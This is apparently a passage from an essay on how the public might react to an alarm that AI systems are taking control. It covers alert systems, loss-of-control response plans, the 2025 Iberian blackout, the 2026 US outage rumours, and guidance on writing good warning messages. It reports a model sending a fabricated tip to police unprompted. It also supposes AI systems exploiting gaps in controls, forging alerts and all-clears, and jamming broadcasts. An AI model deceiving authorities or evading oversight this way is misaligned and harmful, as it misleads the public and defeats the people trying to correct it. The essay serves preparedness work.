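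The clearest political effect of the September warnings may have been on a donor. That month Brockman withdrew a further $25 million he had planned to give to Leading the Future's network, according to *The New York Times*.

### Whether attention lasted

In November the story was still in the news, but it was partly about Coxon himself. At Stanford University on 9 November the political scientist Robert Reich asked him why he had kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" and then said, "I like money, bro." He also admitted that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave Anthropic and that he might return to an AI company, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. People on social media ridiculed him, and a few days later he promised to give the value of the shares to AI safety organisations.

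The episode was awkward because giving up his Anthropic shares had been one reason to believe him, though he had said in September that he still held OpenAI stock.

Coxon was outside Anthropic's headquarters with protesters on the day its shares began trading. He told AFP that slowing the companies down was now "a political problem" that only political action would solve. The demands had also become more specific since September, when Coxon's critics complained that he named nothing anyone could stop. The protesters wanted a ban on AI that can build its own successors without human help, and those outside OpenAI five days earlier had wanted a treaty.

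So attention shrank but did not disappear. A few hundred people were still marching in December, three months after the post, and some newly elected members of Congress had campaigned on regulating AI. The response to *The AI Doc* in cinemas had disappointed Daniel Roher, but its release on Netflix in mid-September gave it a second chance with a much larger audience. In the issue-attention cycle, the public was past the first alarm, and campaigners were starting to see how difficult a remedy would be.

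### Was it panic or complacency?

The recorded responses were reading, asking questions, sharing, donating and, for a small number of people, marching. None of this was panic, and even the customers who reviewed their security did so in meetings. This was to be expected, because a forecast gives people no immediate danger to flee. The September response doesn't show whether people would panic if a takeover were under way.

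Some people could more fairly be called complacent. Someone who believes that AI may kill her children but has never written to a politician about it has failed to do something easy. There must be many like her, since well over half of Americans told pollsters they feared the worst, while no street protest drew more than a thousand people. Others could see nothing useful to do, and it would be unfair to call them complacent. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he also mentioned *The Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

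Many others were probably unconvinced, with some reason, since most industry experts think extinction is unlikely. The polls can't show how many people were unconvinced, helpless or complacent, because pollsters asked people whether they were worried and what companies should do, but hardly ever what they had done themselves. Asking the same people in August and October whether they had contacted a politician, changed how they used AI or given money to a campaign would have been far more informative than asking again whether they were concerned.

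## What would follow an alarm that a takeover was under way

Nobody has issued a genuine takeover alarm, so any account of what would follow one is inference. Parts of that inference rest on solid evidence, because people have lost power without explanation, received forged alerts and heard officials contradict one another. The most useful cases are the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 and a series of computer failures in the United States in November 2026, which some people took for the start of a planned collapse. Neither shows how people would respond to an enemy that could imitate their relatives.

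### Who could raise the alarm

In the United States, the president can interrupt radio and television nationwide through the Emergency Alert System, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs. A separate system sends alerts to phones, and state and local officials can use both in their own areas. Britain and many other countries can also send an alert to every phone in an area. The designers of these systems mainly had storms and attacks in mind, so a takeover alarm would probably have to go out under a general heading such as civil danger.

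AI companies might learn of a takeover before any government, because they watch their own systems most closely, but they have sometimes been slow to notice or report trouble. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026. The company said the tip went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia that an agent had breached a government health portal. The article's author is an executive at a security company and wants more monitoring, but a takeover that went unnoticed for that long could be well advanced before anyone raised an alarm.

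A company could also publish a warning itself, or an employee could post one on X, as Jacob Coxon did with his forecast. A government would then have to decide whether to believe it. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* argues that a laboratory's internal warning should not allow a state governor to claim emergency powers unless outsiders have examined it. Many governors can suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property in an emergency, so there is good reason to ask for proof. But getting proof takes time, so a careful government would tend to issue a true alarm late.

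Officials may also hold back a warning because of the economic damage it would do. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American officials said publicly that an attack was coming, while President Zelensky urged calm. He later said that a franker warning would have cost the Ukrainian economy billions of dollars a month.

### What the published plans cover

The American government's most detailed guidance deals with accidents during training and testing. On 16 October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling a "control incident". The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines this as an AI agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An agent that an attacker has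 tricked doesn't count, because the agencies regard it as following instructions. The practices ask operators to build ways of stopping agents quickly and to expect agents to frequently find and exploit gaps in the controls. The last practice, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, is to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, which would produce an incident disclosure rather than an alarm.

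Gruetzemacher (2026) found very little work on what to do once a system is operating outside human control. His framework divides the task into response (containing the system and neutralising the threat) and resilience (infrastructure and institutions that could limit the damage). *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, addresses governments and developers. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) offers policymakers measures they could take now. RAND also ran an exercise four times in which players acting as the president's senior security advisers had to recommend a response to a scenario called Robot Insurgency (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

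Governments differ in how far they have prepared. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the UK government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. A British minister, asked how departments coordinate their preparations for loss of control, replied that many experts took the possibility seriously and described research at the government's AI Security Institute, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The UK Government (2026) has invited views for a review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the national framework for responding to crises. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* warns that Australia could end up relying on cyberattack arrangements that don't suit the problem. China already classes AI security incidents alongside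 natural disasters in its emergency planning, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen that November, they promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. A working channel could stop either government from mistaking a runaway system for an attack by the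 other. The public might also find it hard to dismiss an alarm that both rivals confirmed.

Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, describes AI executives rehearsing for a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to twelve months, though OpenAI said it didn't treat its scenarios as inevitable. The planning described in the article focuses on educating Congress and on the political revolt that would follow a catastrophe. Households would have to rely on general advice, such as that of a British campaign in October 2026, which encouraged people to keep three days' supplies.

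### What people would be able to check

Someone who gets a tornado warning can look at the sky, but someone who gets a takeover alarm might have no similar way to check it. A power cut looks the same whether a storm, a foreign army or an AI system caused it, and if the power stayed on, people would see nothing unusual. Going indoors might not help, since the danger might reach people through the services they rely on at home.

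The usual ways of confirming a warning could fail too. In Hawaii in 2018, the phone networks jammed from heavy use. In a takeover, the networks might be down, or they might work but carry false answers. When rumours of a nationwide blackout spread in November 2026, the chatbot Grok correctly told users that no blackout was planned, and a newspaper quoted it as a fact-checker. People used to checking rumours with a chatbot would probably ask one about a takeover.

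### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12.33 pm on Monday 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity within seconds. Trains stopped between stations, card machines stopped working, and mobile networks faded during the afternoon as the backup batteries at their masts ran down. Most places had power again by the next morning. Until then, tens of millions of people knew there had been a very large failure but not what had caused it.

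Rumours spread before there was an official explanation. A fake CNN story had Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, blaming a Russian cyberattack. Another story claimed that Portugal's grid operator had blamed a rare atmospheric phenomenon, but the operator denied saying so. Politicians also speculated about the cause. Juan Manuel Moreno, the president of Andalusia, said that everything pointed to a cyberattack, while António Costa, the president of the European Council, said there was no sign of one. Seven weeks passed before the Spanish government reported that voltage on the grid had risen out of control and that there was no evidence of a cyberattack.

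People in the streets were mostly calm and often helpful. Volunteers directed traffic, and strangers gathered round parked cars to listen to the radio. Shops sold out of battery radios, candles and bottled water. The Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said rescuers had helped about 35,000 passengers from stranded trains. Spain put some 30,000 police officers on duty, and the night passed without serious disorder. Some of the worst harm came from people's own precautions. Three members of a family in Galicia died, apparently from generator fumes.

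The official investigations of the blackout focused on the grid, so accounts of how people behaved come largely from reporters and the authorities. It was also a mild spring day, and power returned before most households ran short of anything. Even so, many people suspected an attack but did not turn on one another.

Radio turned out to be the best source of news, because listeners needed neither the internet nor mains power and everyone heard the same bulletins. Listeners also knew the presenters' voices, but in a takeover a familiar voice would be weaker evidence that a broadcast was real, because an AI system can copy it. Familiar presenters also helped make hoaxes such as *Ghostwatch* convincing. But a forger would still need control of a transmitter.

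### A week of outages in America

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, separate faults hit Microsoft's email, JPMorgan Chase's online banking, Apple and the National Security Agency's classified network. A failed router led aviation officials to halt departures across the country. None of the organisations that confirmed an outage blamed hackers, according to IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'*.

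Social media users had been predicting a blackout since late October. Hindustan Times' *‘Blackout’ conspiracy theories spread amid planned emergency alert system test across US* (2026) quotes a viral post that said "everything connected to the internet will be hacked" on 17 November. The post said bank balances would show zero and the internet would stay down for three months while "an advanced AI system" repaired it. A real one-minute test of the Emergency Alert System was scheduled for that day. *Emergency alert test today is real. A blackout is not* lists other real events that could have added to the confusion, including a Pentagon programme called FORTRESS America that protects the military's access to energy. JPMorgan's customers also had trouble reaching their accounts on 16 November, which would have looked like confirmation to anyone who had read the post.

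Officials explained the failures in different ways, which did not help. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said flatly that this was not a cyberattack. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said he was 98 per cent certain. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) reports that he also passed on a theory from someone in the technology industry that AI was to blame. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, said in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) that a common cause seemed very unlikely but that nobody could rule it out. On 18 November, after the predicted date had passed, a CISA official said that his team had found only slightly more outages than in the previous 52 weeks, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026).

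Some people stocked up. IBTimes UK cites a Bloomberg report of Costco shoppers buying emergency supplies. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article, mentions "panic buying" of generators in the United States and Britain. Neither source gives sales figures, and the first COVID-19 lockdowns are a reason not to take "panic buying" literally. More worryingly, accounts promoting cryptocurrencies urged people to withdraw their savings from banks, according to Albeu's *How fears of a global blackout on November 17 took hold*.

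Al-Aqidi's *America's outages expose a crisis of trust* gives a good explanation of why the rumours did better than the denials. A warning to stock up on food gives people something to do immediately, while a statement that officials are investigating does not help a stranded passenger decide whether to leave the airport. The rumour had a date, a threat and a precaution, all of which a good official warning needs.

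### Forged alarms and disbelieved ones

Hackers have already broken into official warning systems. In February 2013 they made a Montana television station broadcast an emergency alert that the dead were rising from their graves. In April 2017 someone set off all 156 emergency sirens in Dallas late at night, and 911 received thousands of calls. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder calculated in 2019 that four portable transmitters could send a fake presidential alert to most of the phones in a 50,000-seat stadium.

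In November 2026, the people spreading the blackout rumour altered footage of a real news conference so that President Trump appeared to announce 90 days without electricity. They didn't need to break into anything to do this. An AI system could do the same, and at least one has already sent false information to the authorities without anyone asking it to, in the fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police.

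Forgeries also make a true alarm harder to believe. Suppose that over ten years a country has a 1 in 100 chance of a genuine takeover alarm and will see five convincing forgeries. Someone who receives such an alarm should put the chance that it is real at about 0.2 per cent (0.01 out of 5.01). Suppose also that a genuine alarm always appears in a second, independent source, and that forgers succeed in faking that source once in 100 attempts. If the alarm appears there too, the chance that it is real rises to about 17 per cent (0.01 out of 0.06). A third source of the same kind would raise it to 95 per cent.

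Disbelief would therefore be a reasonable first reaction, though someone who thinks an alarm is probably fake can still take a simple precaution such as storing water. The calculation also depends on the sources being independent. An AI system that controlled the phone networks might fake the second and third sources as easily as the first. It could also send out a forged all-clear, or so many false alarms that people ignored the real one. Officials and journalists would struggle to keep up with it, since they could not keep up even with the rumours people spread in November.

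The safest confirmation would come from a source that doesn't depend on the same networks, such as a fire station or a police officer at the door, but it would be slow. Twenty officers spending three minutes at each of 10,000 homes would need 25 hours.

### What makes a warning message work

According to Mileti and Sorensen's review, a warning should state the danger, place and time, give advice, name its source, use clear and accurate wording, and sound certain. People will look elsewhere for whatever it leaves out.

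Short alerts make people more likely to search for more information before acting. American phone alerts were limited to 90 characters until 2019, when the limit rose to 360 for newer phones. *Milling and Public Warnings* (2018), by Wood, Mileti and colleagues, reports that longer and more complete messages about an imaginary disaster reduced people's need to search first. Nobody has run such an experiment during a real disaster.

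Certainty is the hardest quality to achieve in a takeover alarm, because officials may not know the AI systems' goals or how far the takeover has progressed. They can still be certain about smaller things, such as which areas have lost power and what people there should do next. Moreno's mistake in 2025 was to sound sure about the cause. Residents of Andalusia would have been no worse off if he had said he didn't know the cause and told them which hospitals were open.

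### Two sample alarms

These two invented messages are about the same event in an imaginary region called Northland, where AI systems have got into the electricity grid's controls. The first message is poor.

> EMERGENCY ALERT. Rogue AI has taken control of critical systems. Take appropriate precautions and limit use of devices. Await further information.

The second is better, and at 357 characters it just fits into a modern American phone alert.

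> Northland Emergency Office: AI systems we cannot shut down are cutting power across Northland. Expect more cuts until at least 8 pm today. Stay where you are if safe. Fill bottles with tap water now. Do not act on calls or messages asking for money or passwords. To check this alert, ask at a fire station. News every hour on 98.4 FM (battery or car radio).

The first alarm names no sender, so it reads like a prank. The second names an office that local people can look up or visit. "Rogue AI" and "critical systems" could mean anything from a broken chatbot to a missile launch, and readers who have seen *The Terminator* will imagine something like the film. The second alarm describes what the systems are doing in terms readers can check, such as whether the lights are out. It also admits that nobody can shut the systems down, which is frightening, but officials who left this out would lose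 people's trust as soon as the truth emerged.

The better alarm also gives a place and a time. People outside Northland learn that they don't need to do anything yet, which should keep some cars off the roads, and people inside it learn to expect the emergency to last into the evening. "Until at least 8 pm" also makes clear that it could last longer.

Advice to fill bottles with water is more useful than "take appropriate precautions", which leaves people to work out what to do. Filling bottles takes two minutes, helps if the pumps stop, and gives frightened people something to do. The alert advises people not to act on requests for money or passwords because forgers, human or AI, could exploit the confusion. A longer radio bulletin could also warn against running generators indoors.

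"Await further information" is the worst instruction in the first alarm, because people wouldn't know where that information would come from. They would check anyway, so the second message includes two ways to check without a phone. Fire stations would need to be told before the public, or hundreds of people would ask firefighters who knew nothing about it.

The better alarm still has weaknesses. Two of its seven sentences depend on staff and equipment that a town may not have, and anyone without a battery or car radio would have to ask a neighbour. The alarm also assumes that officials know what is causing the cuts. If they were unsure, they should leave out the cause and keep the rest, since the advice would be the same for any power cut. Unlike a flood, the AI systems would receive the alarm too. They could learn which frequency people were listening to and try to jam or imitate it. Announcing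 the frequency months in advance would not hide it, but would make a sudden change look suspicious.

### When people would cooperate, and when they might not

An orderly public response would look much like Spain's during the blackout of April 2025. It is more likely if something visibly fails soon after the alarm, because people would then need less persuading. It is also more likely if the failure affects everyone in much the same way, since the survivors Drury interviewed cooperated most when they felt they were all in the same danger. It would help if officials spoke with one voice and gave people a few simple jobs. A short emergency would also help, since nearly all the evidence for calm comes from events that lasted minutes, hours or a day.

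People are more likely to disbelieve the alarm if nothing visibly fails. Many specialists expect loss of control to come gradually, so an alarm could reach people while their daily lives were still normal, as Coxon's forecast did. They would read it, ask friends about it and go to work. Disagreement among officials or a recent forgery would strengthen that reaction. Many people would also doubt an official alarm because of its source. In 2024, according to Pew figures that Al-Aqidi cites, 59 per cent of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right only some of the time and 17 per cent never did.

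People could look for someone to blame once the harm became plain. In the spring of 2020 a rumour that 5G phone signals caused COVID-19 led people to set fire to dozens of phone masts in Britain and abuse telephone engineers in the street. One of the masts served a new emergency hospital in Birmingham. After a takeover alarm the obvious targets would be data centres and the staff of AI companies, some of whom might be the only people able to help. Foreigners could also be targets if people blamed another government. Such blame is more likely if officials stay silent about the cause for weeks, or if people learn that a company knew about the danger and kept quiet.

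Banks and shops could run into trouble even if everyone behaved sensibly. Deposit insurance reassures savers that their money is safe, but not that their cards will work. After an alarm about the power grid, a careful household would want some cash. A machine holding £50,000 can serve 250 households that take £200 each, and then word would spread that the cash had run out. Early limits on withdrawals would make the cash last longer, and people would need less of it if shops accepted written promises to pay.

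The two versions could also happen in sequence. People might doubt the alarm in the first hour, help one another through the first night without power, and start looking for someone to blame in the second week. By then hospitals, water companies and farms would all need the same diesel for their generators, and much of the public's trust in the authorities would depend on how fairly officials shared it out.
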